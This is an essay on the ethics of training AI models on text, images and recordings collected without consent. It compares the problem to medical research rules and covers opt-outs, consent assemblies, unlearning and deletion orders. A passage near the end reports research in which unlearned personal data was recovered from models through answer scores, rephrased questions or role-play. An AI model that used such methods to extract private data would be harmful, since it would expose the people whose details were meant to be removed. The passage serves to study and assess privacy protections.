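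Developers can't ask the dead or trace the author of an anonymous comment from 2009, but a platform could ask all its active users. The emergency rule in the Code of Federal Regulations deals with this kind of mixture by requiring researchers to try to reach a relative and to summarise those attempts for the ethics committee when it next reviews the trial. A developer could keep a similar record of whom it tried to ask and how many people answered.

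Direct benefit is the condition that training most clearly fails, even if the chatbot does a lot of good. An author can use the chatbot whether or not the developer trained it on her posts, whereas a patient can get an experimental drug only by being in the trial. Benefit to people in general can still justify research, but under a different rule. For example, the American waiver of consent for research on identifiable records requires minimal risk but no benefit to the patient.

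That makes risk more important. A dying patient may reasonably accept a dangerous drug, but an author faces no danger that would justify a risky use of her text, so the risk has to be small. For most people it is, since a few posts about tomatoes are unlikely to hurt the person who wrote them. But a training set covers far more people than a trial does. If one person in 100,000 suffered a serious harm, such as a model revealing her address to a violent ex-husband, a trial with 1,000 patients would probably harm nobody, while a training set with text about 100 million people would harm about 1,000. An ethics committee that looks only at the risk to each participant would miss the total harm.

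### The case for training without consent

The best argument for training is that a huge number of tiny contributions, most of them already public, add up to something useful to nearly everyone, and no practical procedure could collect permission for each one. Defenders of training can make this argument without comparing training to an emergency.

Even *The German Commons* (Schweter and Genêt, 2025), which presents a dataset of openly licensed text, calls it infeasible to get consent from everyone who originally wrote the text on the web. If a clerk needed five minutes to find and write to each author, contacting 100 million authors would take more than 4,000 working years.

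Each author's contribution is also tiny. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open Swiss language model that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Someone who posted 150,000 words online, enough for a long novel, would have supplied about 200,000 of those tokens, or one part in 75 million. The developers probably don't owe her much, and the model probably wouldn't be noticeably different without her writing.

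Much of the text was also publicly available. People learn from published work without asking, and artists imitate each other's styles. If a student may read ten thousand web pages and imitate their style, why does a company need permission to extract patterns from the same pages with a computer?

Models trained on public writing give people help they could not otherwise afford, such as a free explanation of an eviction notice for a tenant. Authors as a group get the same help. A sensible person might well accept a rule that allows training on everyone's public writing and lets everyone use the resulting models, much as people accept taxes that pay for roads.

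### The case against

Training on public text also lacks the accountability of taxation. A parliament sets taxes, publishes the rates and answers to the people who pay, whereas a company that trains on public text decides for itself what to take and what to charge for the result.

Developers could have asked most authors for consent through the platforms those authors still use, without having to write 100 million letters, and left out people who said no. If one author's text adds almost nothing to a model, leaving it out would barely affect the model.

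*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) tested how respecting websites' refusals of AI crawlers affects model performance. The researchers trained small models, with 1.5 billion weights each, on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. One model learned from the whole collection, and another only from sites that were not refusing AI crawlers in January 2025. Excluding the other sites removed 8% of the text. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the first model averaged 42.5% and the second 42.8%. That small lead comes entirely from one test, so the result is best treated as a tie. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, about 4% of the remaining text, the average was 42.6%.

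The refusals did hurt performance in some subjects. The model trained without the refused pages was worse at questions about facts from tables and lists, and easier to fool with doctored claims. In a later experiment, adding back pages from medical publishers improved medical knowledge. So a developer can probably respect the refusals made so far without losing much, unless it is building a medical model. We can't tell from the experiment what would happen if most sites refused, or how much performance larger models would lose.

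A stricter developer could use only text in the public domain or under an open licence. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) collects eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources. Two models trained on it, with seven billion weights each, performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with a similar amount of computing. This undermines the claim that useful models are impossible without a waiver. But those Llama models date from 2023 and are far behind today's best, so there might still be too little open text to train a leading model. Schweter and Genêt found 154 billion tokens of open German text, about 1% of what the Apertus model used in all languages. An open licence also falls short of informed consent. Someone who released an essay under one in 2012 agreed to copying but probably never thought of AI, and the people she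 wrote about did not consent to either use.

The claim that one person adds almost nothing also fails in the cases where consent is most delicate. If a training set contains only two million tokens in a small language, a woman who wrote 200,000 of them supplied a tenth of the model's training data in that language. The only patient who blogs about a rare disease may also have supplied a large share of the data about it.

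Publishing something doesn't mean consenting to every use of it. Pistilli and Trevelin describe how the company Clearview AI collected billions of photos from social media and other sites without telling anyone, and built a face recognition tool that police forces came to use. People had posted those photos publicly, but for friends and customers to see. According to Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush*, most website publishers want Google to crawl their pages for its search engine, but many don't want it to train AI on them. This distinction makes sense because a search engine sends readers to the site, while a chatbot may replace it.

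The comparison between AI training and a student's learning is harder to answer. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, argues that people are responsible for how they use each other's work, while AI models aren't. We can praise James Joyce for what he made of the *Odyssey*, and blame a plagiarist. Bozenhard thinks this difference could support a right to restrict AI training without restricting human learning, though he hasn't yet defined that right. But a photocopier can't take responsibility either, and we hold its owner responsible instead. Scale seems a better reason to treat the two cases differently. A student who learns an illustrator's style competes with her for a few commissions, while an image generator can offer that style to all her clients at once.

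*AI Art is Theft* (Goetze, 2024) argues that image generators depend on an unethical kind of labour theft. "Theft" is an awkward word, because illustrators still have their pictures. The most persuasive part of the complaint is that they have supplied work, without being asked or paid, to a product that may take their jobs. Participants in medical research rarely face anything like that.

Private profit matters less than critics suggest, because the emergency rule also lets drug companies profit from trials. But the rule requires researchers to publish the results and describe the participants, and no general law makes AI companies disclose as much about their training data. The complaint about disclosure hardly applies to the Apertus developers, who released the programs that rebuild their training data.

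The case for training without consent therefore shows that developers shouldn't need a signed form from everyone. They should still tell people, honour refusals and submit to outside review, since all of these are feasible. It remains unclear which substitute for consent would make them do so.

### Deferred consent and proxies

An emergency can justify treating a dying patient before seeking consent, but text remains just as usable while a developer asks permission. A developer who asks before training is seeking permission for a secondary use of existing posts, not deferring consent. One who trains first and asks later is deferring consent without an emergency to justify it.

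Asking for consent afterwards can still be worthwhile, because it can cover what happens next. The American Medical Association's code of ethics requires doctors to ask participants in emergency research afterwards for consent to *further* participation. A developer could similarly tell a platform's users that it trained its last model on their posts and ask whether it may use them for the next one. It would have to count a missing reply as neither agreement nor refusal. If a tenth of users reply and four fifths of those agree, the developer has consent from 8% of users and can make only a rather unreliable guess about those who didn't reply.

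Most authors can answer for themselves and don't need a proxy, but in practice website owners often decide for them. Bozenhard discusses an argument by the philosopher James McIntyre, who compares a website to an art gallery. On this view, a website owner may forbid crawlers that collect data for AI, just as a gallery owner may forbid photography. Artists who want protection can negotiate with the owner.

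Bozenhard replies that few artists have the power to negotiate with a prestigious gallery, let alone with Instagram. Meta has trained AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007. In many countries users have no practical way to opt out, and an artist who leaves the platform loses her audience. As *Training AI on User-Generated Content* notes, platforms either license users' posts to AI firms or train their own models on them, so they profit from consenting on users' behalf. No ethics committee would accept a daughter's consent on a relative's behalf if she had the same conflict of interest, such as being paid by a drug company to sign.

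If a website's owner refuses to let developers train on the site's content, they should respect that, because it is the owner's site and the refusal also protects the authors. But the owner's agreement shouldn't be enough, because the permission the owner is selling belongs partly to other people.

Software could also act as a proxy by predicting each person's privacy choices. Kyi and colleagues object that such a program would need a lot of personal data. The proposed model of an incapacitated patient has the same problem, but it is easier to justify because the patient can't speak for herself.

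### A waiver from an independent committee

A waiver works best for a project with a clear purpose. A committee can find out which records a hospital wants to use, what the model will do and who will keep it. It can then decide whether the risk is minimal and whether the hospital could carry out the project without a waiver.

It can't do this for a general model, which people may use for anything from homework to blackmail, but it could review the sources of the training data. It might approve parliamentary debates, approve old newspapers after a search for private addresses, and refuse support forums for people with serious illnesses. That would be much cheaper than asking every author, and fairer than the approach in European law, which lets developers apply the legitimate interests test to themselves.

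Such a committee would need some protection from the companies that depend on it. Developers shouldn't be able to choose its members or quietly take a rejected dataset to a more lenient committee, and the emergency rule's requirement to disclose rejections would be easy to copy. The committee can judge whether a forum post might expose someone, but if illustrators and other authors have a right to payment, only they or someone they have authorised can waive it.

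### Opt-out

The Apertus developers went further than most to honour opt-outs by applying them retroactively. Web collections usually respect a site's robots.txt file, if at all, only as it stands on the day a crawler visits. The developers instead checked the January 2025 files of the million English sites and the million other sites that supplied the most text. If a site refused AI crawlers, they removed everything from it going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest. A refusal can therefore count even if the owner makes it years after the first crawl, provided that training hasn't started.

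The method still has gaps. The developers treated a missing file as permission, and they apparently would not have checked a site too small for either list. Text from sites that refused also remains in copies elsewhere. In Fan and colleagues' collection, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words with the *New York Times* website. After the researchers removed every site that refused, the figure was still 0.267%, largely because other sites had republished the articles.

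The developers did less for people mentioned in the text. They searched for email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers and replaced them with markers. That search would catch a father's email address but miss a sentence saying that he used to be the harbour master in a named village and now thinks his daughter is stealing from him.

Opt-out is a reasonable rule for adults who publish on their own websites, know about AI training and can refuse in a few minutes. It works badly for people who post on someone else's site, and it doesn't work at all for people who appear in a stranger's post. It also lets a company choose the default, as Shoptet did for its Czech shops.

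### Consent assemblies

Kyi and colleagues propose that a randomly chosen group should decide for everyone affected. They call it a consent assembly and model it on citizens' assemblies, such as those that discussed abortion and same-sex marriage in Ireland. It would work as follows:

1. **Request.** A company or regulator describes in writing what data it wants processed, why, and what the effects might be. A neutral body, such as the national data protection authority, organises the assembly.
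2. **Selection.** Citizens' assemblies usually invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random and draw 30 to 200 members by lottery from those who accept, so that the group resembles the population in age, gender, income and so on. A consent assembly might also balance members' attitudes to privacy. Nobody with a professional or personal interest in the decision may join.
3. **Learning.** Companies, lawyers, engineers and campaigners explain the proposal and answer questions.
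4. **Deliberation.** Members discuss it in small groups and full sessions with a neutral facilitator. They consider a purpose, such as training image generators, so that each company doesn't need its own assembly. They can also negotiate terms.
5. **Decision.** They accept the proposal, accept it with conditions or reject it. Only recommendations that at least 75% of members support go forward.
6. **Renewal.** If the technology or the law changes, a new group of members reconsiders the decision.

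Individuals could still opt out of whatever the assembly decided.

In one example, a start-up offers several platforms money for their users' pictures. The platforms would hand over pictures only from users who once agreed to "sharing data with third parties". But some of those users have since deleted their accounts, and many of the photos show people whom nobody tagged. The data protection authority selects some assembly members who have uploaded photos to these platforms and some who haven't, since both may appear in the pictures. It also holds a separate assembly for women and racialised people, because AI systems have harmed these groups before. The members question the start-up, the platforms and independent experts, then refuse the request. They think the users' earlier agreement can't cover a technology they had no reason to expect. The start-up may come back with a request limited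 to pictures uploaded since people learned about generative AI.

This is a design proposal, and its inventors wrote the ending, so the refusal doesn't show what a real assembly would do. Real citizens' assemblies seem able to agree. In one study that Kyi and colleagues cite, 75% of proposals won the support of more than 90% of members. But members usually revise proposals until most people can accept them, which is easier for a climate policy than for a yes-or-no question about someone's photos.

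The assembly needs a rule for votes that fall short of the 75% threshold. If 60 of 100 members want to refuse, the assembly makes no recommendation, and a company might take that as permission to continue. Since the assembly is supposed to replace consent, failing to reach 75% in favour should count as a refusal.

Assemblies can also miss small groups. If 1% of the population cares for a parent with dementia, an assembly of 100 people chosen at random has a 37% chance of including none of them. Organisers can reserve places, but only for groups they think of. Kyi and colleagues suggest separate assemblies for people with special needs, which would help people with early dementia but not those who can no longer follow the discussion.

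The hardest question is where the assembly gets its authority. A tribal council can decide for the tribe because its members belong to a political community with a government, whereas people who once uploaded a holiday photo to the same website have no such community. Kyi and colleagues concede that European law expects individual consent, and suggest that assemblies could set a default that each person could then change. This is the most promising version, and it amounts to an opt-out or opt-in arrangement in which a representative group sets the default, rather than the company that wants the data.

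Unions offer a different kind of collective decision because their members have authorised them. Pistilli and Trevelin describe agreements that the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA made with two voice companies, Replica Studios and Narrativ. The union negotiated the terms, and each actor can opt in or out. It remains unclear how well this protects actors, but it combines bargaining power with personal choice, which neither a platform's licence nor an individual opt-out does.

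### The choirs

The Serpentine, a public gallery in London, has tried collective decisions on a small scale. In 2024 it invited 15 British community choirs to record songs by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, who used the recordings to train AI models for an exhibition called *The Call*. The singers knew from the start that the recordings were for training. *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, named the Choral Data Trust Experiment. As data steward, Ding was the singers' main point of contact, and two co-authors worked for the gallery, so this is an account by the organisers.

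The steward held online meetings to explain how training works and where singers might want more say. In a survey that followed, with more than 100 responses, only 4% were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model on the recordings for the exhibition, but over 25% were uncomfortable with other people doing so. Singers were judging who would use the recordings and why, which a single "AI training" checkbox can't record. They also cared more about the group than about themselves, as 92% wanted credit for their choir and only 34% wanted it for their own part. Some found it dehumanising to hear their singing called "data".

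The organisers then used Polis, an online tool in which people vote on short statements, to ask about licences. About 90% of voters would share the recordings with users who followed the terms, and about 80% would allow non-commercial uses that credited the choirs and kept the same terms. Ding and colleagues concluded that a Creative Commons licence with those conditions would suit the group. But two of the three opinion clusters opposed public sharing, and such a licence lets anyone who gets a copy pass it on. Even with a dedicated steward and keen participants, only 37 of the hundreds of singers voted. Turnout would probably be much lower on a platform with millions of users.

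Lawyers turned the results into two agreements. In one, the singers used their rights as performers to set terms for later users, including security, credit and payment. The other let soloists, whose voices are recognisable, authorise a company set up by the gallery to exercise their data protection rights. Future Art Ecosystems' *Pioneering a Trusted Data Intermediary for AI Model Training*, a statement from the gallery's own programme, describes shared decision-making and legal constraints as particular challenges.

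Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues (2026), in *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data*, think the experiment didn't go far enough. They distinguish three things a creative community might govern: where its files are stored, the terms on which they circulate, and what others learn from them by training a model. The choirs had a say in the first two and agreed to the training. But they don't decide who may adapt the resulting model, on what terms it circulates, or what happens to it after the exhibition closes.

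This criticism is largely fair. Ding and colleagues did ask singers about sharing the models and planned to use the answers in negotiations with the developers, so the choirs could influence the outcome but had no vote on it. The lack of a vote matters because a singer may care more about who can make new songs in her choir's voice than about who holds a recording of it. Perry and colleagues give the example of the TRANSFER Data Trust, an artists' cooperative whose members vote every quarter and can withdraw work from the shared archive. Even there, members have no equivalent way to withdraw work from a model.

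A group has the most bargaining power before it hands anything over. The choirs could have required a contract stating who would keep the model's weights, whether anyone could publish or sell them, who would approve new uses, and when the developers would delete them. Groups that make a dataset on purpose can demand such a contract, but the people who wrote a billion web pages can't, because they have no steward and the developers already have the pages.

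### Intensive care notes for a sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and its early signs are easy to miss. Suppose a hospital wants to train a model on the notes of past intensive care patients to warn staff of sepsis sooner.

Using only notes from patients who can agree would fail for the same reason as in the INCEPTION trial. Notes from patients who died would be missing, so the model would not be trained on the most dangerous cases. Relatives could answer for them, but those who reply may differ from those who don't, and they may guess wrong about what the patient would have wanted.

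An independent committee should therefore be able to waive consent. The purpose is narrow, the benefit goes to future patients in the same condition, and there is no obvious way to build the model from other people's records. The committee should still require the hospital to tell survivors and let them refuse before training begins, since waiting a few weeks does no harm. It should also honour any objection that a patient recorded earlier or a relative reports. If many objections come from one community, the model may work worse for its members, so the hospital would need to test for that and find out why people are refusing.

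The waiver should cover the model as well as the notes, because free-text notes may mention a wife's drinking or a son's arrest, and a model trained on them can sometimes reproduce such details. If the hospital later wants to sell the model, or give the notes to a company building a general chatbot, that should require a new decision. The dispute over Foresight was about this kind of change of purpose.

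### Forum posts about a parent with dementia

A woman writes on a carers' forum for three years about her father, who has dementia. The forum's owner offers the archive to a developer of general-purpose models.

The woman can agree to the use of her own words, and the developer could ask her through the forum. She may be entitled to decide for her father about other matters, but a proxy has to follow his wishes or serve his interests, and he gains nothing from having a chatbot learn about his incontinence. She also has an interest of her own, because she wrote the posts to get help for herself. The forum's owner is in an even worse position to agree for him, because the owner would be paid.

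A committee could reasonably waive consent for a limited study, such as one on when carers become exhausted, if the researchers kept the posts secure and published only general findings. It couldn't apply the same reasoning to a general model with unlimited uses. A consent assembly might set a sensible default for health forums. Kyi and colleagues have thought about people like him, as their example of untagged people in photographs shows, but he still couldn't take part or opt out.

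Developers should leave such forums out of general training sets unless someone has made a better arrangement. This would probably do little harm to a model's performance for most purposes, since the models in Fan and colleagues' experiment lost little when all news sites were removed from their training data. The loss may be larger for models meant to advise carers, because other carers know what to say when a parent wants to go home to a house sold decades ago. A forum could share that knowledge by asking members to choose posts and rewrite them, keeping the advice but removing details that identify anyone, including the person being cared for.

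### Archive recordings of an Indigenous language

A national archive holds 1960s recordings of an Indigenous language. Most of the speakers have died, and a developer wants to use the recordings and transcripts to train a speech model.

The archive's permission is not enough, even though it owns the tapes and may own the copyright. The archive is in the same position as a platform, and its refusal should count for more than its agreement. Open Future's *Publishing cultural heritage data in the age of AI* points out that such institutions designed their access rules for people who consult one work at a time, and now face demands for whole collections. An archivist who would play a story to a visiting student has never had to decide whether a company may copy every story.

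Opt-out is especially unsuitable for small language communities. The Apertus developers kept text in more than 1,800 languages and treated the absence of a refusal as permission. A community with few websites, perhaps none large enough for the developers to check, could find its language in a model because nobody had objected. Since there is so little text in a small language, each speaker's words count for much more than one part in 75 million.

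If the people has an institution its members accept, that institution should decide, following its own rules or, at a minimum, the CARE principles. It can separate everyday speech from ceremonial songs and consult the speakers' families. Any speakers who are still alive should also agree for themselves. An ethics committee may add conditions but shouldn't overrule a refusal. If no accepted institution exists, the archive should wait. Only decaying tapes are urgent, and the archive can copy those without letting anyone train on them.

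The institution should also negotiate over what model is built and who controls it. It might want a speech recogniser for its schools, trained on its own computers or under a contract that gives it the weights, but refuse to let the same recordings be used for a general product. If the developer insists on buying the recordings outright, the institution can refuse and look for another partner, as long as the archive hasn't already handed over the files.

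## What should happen when consent is refused later, or was never valid?

A patient who wakes up in hospital and refuses to stay in a trial can stop the injections and follow-up visits. She may also want the researchers to delete what they recorded while she was unconscious, and American and European rules differ on this.

### Leaving a trial

According to *Withdrawing from FDA-Regulated Clinical Trials*, a summary by the University of Utah's ethics committee (IRB), researchers in American trials regulated by the FDA must keep all the data they collected before a participant withdrew, and the consent form may not offer to remove it. After she withdraws, they need her consent to look at her medical record for the study, but they may check public records to see whether she is alive.

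According to HHS's 2010 *Guidance on withdrawal of subject*, the FDA's reason is that the study would not be scientifically valid otherwise. As the INCEPTION figures showed, dropping patients can reverse a trial's result. In 1996, the FDA had similarly cited bias from studying only consenting patients as a reason to allow a trial without consent.

Outside FDA trials, HHS allows researchers to keep the data but doesn't require it. Someone studying social networks in a town, for example, may agree to drop everything collected from one resident. OHRP's *Guidance on Important Considerations for When Participation of Human Subjects in Research* (2008), a draft by the federal Office for Human Research Protections, used a tumour sample as an example. If the patient leaves the study before the laboratory has tested her sample, the laboratory may not test it, but researchers may keep analysing a result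 obtained before she left. The draft applied the same rules to emergency patients who had not been asked for consent, but the final version has no section on them.

European law treats patients who withdraw their consent differently from patients who never gave it. Under Article 28 of *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014), a patient who agreed to a trial and then withdraws can't stop researchers from using data they obtained with her consent. Article 35 covers emergency patients whom researchers enrolled before asking for consent. If such a patient later refuses, the researchers must tell her that she has a right to object to the use of her data. The regulation gives no reason for the difference, but it may be that the first patient's valid consent still covers what happened before she withdrew, while the second patient never consented at all.

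The article doesn't say what researchers must do when someone objects, which weakens this right. The European Commission's *Question and Answers on the interplay between the Clinical Trials Regulation and the GDPR* explains that consent to join a trial is a safeguard for the patient and usually not the legal basis for using her data. That basis is more often the public interest or the researchers' legitimate interests, so her refusal doesn't automatically make the use unlawful. If she had a serious reaction to the drug, the company must still report it. If she dies before answering, the GDPR no longer covers her data, and national law may set the conditions.

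The European rule is fairer to people who never agreed to take part, but it can make the result unreliable if many of them object. Researchers can limit the damage by publishing how many people objected in each treatment group, so that readers can estimate how much the missing patients might change the conclusion.

The FDA's argument for keeping data hardly helps the developer of a general chatbot. A drug trial can reach the wrong conclusion if one patient's data is missing, but a chatbot doesn't get anything wrong because it was trained without one man's forum posts. The argument does apply to a hospital's sepsis model, which needs the records of patients who died. Other developers who keep data after an objection have to rely mainly on the claim that removing it is too difficult or expensive.

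### Why a model is harder to correct than a database

A trial database has a row for each patient, so researchers could delete one row and recalculate the result in minutes. A model's weights hold no separate record of each passage in the training data, because each passage changed many weights slightly. LaLonde's *Explaining model disgorgement* compares wanting data back out of a model to wanting your butter back after you have baked it into a cake.

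People can sometimes extract a passage of training data from a model word for word, so the comparison with butter in a cake is only partly right. *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, describes models as compressed versions of their training data. It adds that outsiders can sometimes work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. That alone could expose someone if the set came from, for example, a forum for people with HIV. The report therefore divides erasure into deleting the data and deleting its influence on the model.

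### Five ways to respond to a refusal

Suppose a man posted his name, postcode and diagnosis on a patients' forum, and a developer trained a chatbot on the post. He now asks the developer to remove the post.

The cheapest response is to leave the post out of the next training run, since developers train new models anyway. The developer deletes its stored copy, searches for copies from other websites and puts the man on an exclusion list. Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, writes in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining* that companies do this and don't retrain their existing models. Kota defends the practice as the most honest answer available but concedes that no regulator has tested it in enforcement. The current model stays as it was, however, and if the developer trains the next one partly on its answers, some of the man's details could pass into the new model.

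A developer can also filter the chatbot's answers. A second program checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks any that contain both the man's name and his postcode. This is quick and fairly cheap, but a filter that looks for exact words may miss a translation or a paraphrase. The developer also has to keep a list of the facts that people want removed. If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone can run the model without the filter.

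Unlearning changes the weights themselves. The developer collects the passages to remove, along with a sample of other text. A program then adjusts the weights to make those passages less probable, which is roughly training in reverse, while training normally on the sample to preserve the model's other abilities. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) states the usual goal, which is that the altered model should behave like one trained from scratch on the same data without the removed part. Unlearning takes far less computation than retraining, but the result is hard to check because the model to compare it with doesn't exist unless somebody trains it. *The AI right to unlearn*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that experts don't agree on what counts as success.

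For a developer who wants to keep the model, full retraining is the most reliable remedy, provided the developer finds every copy of the post. IAPP calls the cost of retraining after every request astronomical. A developer could collect requests and retrain once or twice a year, but the man might wait for months.

The last option is to destroy the model. Deleting the files is easy, but everyone who relied on the model loses it, and the developer loses what it built from material that people gave willingly. Even then, copies that others have downloaded remain in use.

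How much work it takes to remove data depends partly on choices the developer made before anyone objected. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) lists several, including splitting the training data into compartments and training a separate component on each. With 20 equal compartments, removing one post means repeating a twentieth of the training. But the saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If 20 people each ask to have one post removed at the same time, and the posts are in random compartments, the developer should expect to repeat about 64% of the training (1 − 0.95²⁰).

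Another is **differential privacy**, which adds random noise during training so that no single person's data can change the result much. In its simplest form, if two training sets differ only in one person's data, the probability of any outcome can differ by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is 0.1, one probability can be at most about 11% higher than the other. The noise tends to make the model less accurate. Differential privacy also protects the man only from exposure, so it doesn't resolve his objection if he doesn't want the developer to use his post at all.

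### Can people recover unlearned material?

Recent tests of unlearning are discouraging. In one test reported in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers recovered 97% of the postcodes that a model had supposedly lost. The model no longer gave them in ordinary answers, but the researchers could still identify them from the scores it assigned to possible answers. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that a model can pass the standard tests and still reveal the same material when a user rephrases the question or sets up a role-play.

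Removed material can also come back by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that further training on harmless text tends to restore it, and attributed this to the text's syntax. This matters in practice because developers often keep training a model after its first release. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) describes a similar weakness in image generators, where a few pictures were enough to restore removed content, although this worked less well when the unlearning had gone deeper.

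*Cascade* (2026) presents a newer removal method that left less text recoverable than the other practical methods in one of its tests, though some of those kept more of the model's general ability. The paper also reports that, on questions about cyberattacks, another method produced no exact matches with the removed material, but its answers partly overlapped with it. A test that counted only exact matches would have missed this partial recovery.

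Many of these researchers were trying hard to get the material back, and some used internal scores that ordinary users can't see. Unlearning may therefore protect the man reasonably well if the developer keeps the weights private and filters the answers. It protects him much less if the weights are public, because anyone can run the recovery methods or keep the old version.

### What regulators have ordered

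The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has ordered companies to delete models as well as data. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it, though the company had already collapsed. In 2021 the photo storage company Everalbum, which was still in business, agreed to delete face recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures. The FTC had accused it of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping photos after people closed their accounts.

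In 2022 the owner of Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected without parents' permission. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar condition in 2023, after its face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Both companies settled with the Federal Trade Commission, so their cases did not test in court how far the agency's power goes. The cases also involved fairly specialised products. Destroying a general model over one improper page in a billion would be a far harsher remedy.

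In Europe, the main guidance is Opinion 28/2024, which the European Data Protection Board adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. It says training a model on unlawfully processed personal data may make it unlawful to use the model later, unless the developer has made the model anonymous. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify the people in the training data or extract their data with queries. National regulators judge each case separately.

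Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists possible remedies ranging from a fine or a temporary restriction to deleting some people's data, the whole dataset or the model. Regulators must keep the remedy proportionate and consider whether the developer could retrain the model instead. NALSAR Tech Law Forum, an Indian law blog, argues that the GDPR's right to erasure was designed for conventional data processing and fits machine learning badly.

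The evidence on unlearning makes the anonymity test harder to pass, because a developer that relies on unlearning can't call its model anonymous if testers can recover most of the postcodes. If the model does pass, the original violation should not affect the lawfulness of using it, as long as that use involves no personal data, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. This generous result makes sense for a law about personal data, but it doesn't address an illustrator's complaint that the company took her work.

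Later guidance still stresses proportion. The French regulator CNIL confirms in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* that people can exercise their rights over a model as well as a dataset, unless the model is anonymous. It then asks for "realistic and proportionate solutions", which leaves developers considerable discretion.

Judges disagree about whether a model contains the works it was trained on. In November 2025 England's High Court held that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. A week later a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics that users could get the chatbot to reproduce. That year's settlement between Anthropic and book authors did not resolve the question, since it required the company to destroy its pirated files but not its models.

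The GDPR also gives developers a reason not to ask for consent, because relying on it can leave them with a stricter duty if the person later refuses. The European Commission explains that when someone withdraws the consent that was the legal basis for using their data, the developer must stop using the data and delete it unless it has another legal basis. There is no exception for research. A developer that relies on legitimate interests instead can try to show that its interests outweigh the person's objection.

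### Dachau and Henrietta Lacks

These rules don't settle whether it is right to benefit from something obtained wrongly. Medical ethicists have argued about that for decades, mostly over two cases.

In 1942 and 1943, Nazi doctors put prisoners at the Dachau concentration camp into tanks of ice water to learn how airmen might survive in cold seas. About 80 to 90 prisoners died. In the 1980s Robert Pozos, who studied hypothermia at the University of Minnesota, wanted to republish and analyse the results, because researchers could not ethically let volunteers get that cold. Arnold Relman, the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, refused to publish them. In 1990 the journal published a review by the surgeon Robert Berger, who found inconsistent records and signs of fabrication, and concluded that the data was scientifically worthless.

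The second case began in 1951, when doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took cells from the tumour of Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman with cervical cancer, without asking her permission to use them for research. She died that year. Her cells, known as HeLa, were the first human cells to multiply indefinitely in a laboratory. Researchers used them to test the polio vaccine and in many later studies, and companies sold them. Her family found out about the cells only in the 1970s.

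In 2013 scientists published the HeLa genome, again without asking Henrietta Lacks's family, whose own genes it partly revealed. The US National Institutes of Health then agreed with the family that researchers would have to apply for access and that relatives would sit on the group reviewing the applications. In 2023 Lacks's estate reached a confidential settlement with Thermo Fisher, which it had sued for selling products made with the cells.

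### Is it wrong to waste the benefit?

The simplest argument for using such material is that destroying it helps nobody who was wronged and may deprive people of something that could save them. HeLa is the best example, because destroying the cells in 1975 would have set back medical research and done nothing for Lacks. If Berger is right that the Dachau data is unreliable, the argument fails there, because destroying the data would deprive nobody of a benefit. Anyone who makes this argument first has to show that the material is useful.

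It applies to a finished model, but less strongly than it first appears. Nobody may repeat the Dachau experiments, so reliable results from them would have been irreplaceable. A developer can usually train another model, and Fan and colleagues' small models lost little by leaving out the sites that refused. If that also holds for large models, destroying one mostly wastes money, computing power and time rather than knowledge. People who depend on the model would still suffer if it were suddenly withdrawn, which is a reason to give the developer a deadline for replacing it.

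### Does using it make you complicit?

Some critics of Pozos thought that a scientist who used the Dachau results would become complicit in the crime. He couldn't be complicit in the ordinary sense, because nothing he did in 1988 could contribute to a murder in 1942. A better objection is that citing the data like any other research treats the experiments as a normal part of science. An author can partly avoid this by stating plainly how the Nazi doctors got the data.

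A developer that took the material itself is more than complicit, because it is profiting from its own conduct. "Complicity" fits a hospital that later buys the model. The hospital took nothing, but unlike a scientist citing a dead Nazi doctor, it pays a company that may use the money to collect more data in the same way. The objection to buying is therefore mostly about future collection, and a hospital could answer it by buying only from developers that have changed their methods.

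If the model still outputs the man's postcode, each output is a new disclosure, and whoever runs the model is responsible for it. These disclosures are now a bigger problem than complicity in the old wrong.

### Does it encourage others to do the same?

Researchers have less reason to follow the rules if they can publish their results however they got them. That is a good reason for journals to reject unethical studies in general, but a weaker reason to reject the Dachau data, because the prospect of publication 45 years later is unlikely to have led anyone to experiment on prisoners in a concentration camp.

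The deterrence argument is much stronger for AI companies, which train new models all the time and watch what their competitors get away with. It applies only to future data collection. Deleting a finished model can still serve as a penalty, but a large enough fine would also deter companies, and the public could keep using the model.

Deletion orders may also be a poor deterrent because they tend to come late. Suppose a company gains $10 million by not asking for permission and has a one-in-four chance of getting caught. A penalty deters it only if it costs the company more than $40 million. An order to delete a model that the company replaced two years ago costs it almost nothing. To deter the company, the order would have to cover the dataset and any newer models built from it, or come with a fine.

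### What do the victims want?

Respect for victims is the hardest of these arguments to apply, because victims may disagree with one another. Some survivors of Nazi experiments wanted nobody to use the results, while others thought that using them to save lives would give their suffering some purpose. Most of the people who died at Dachau left no record of their views on the question.

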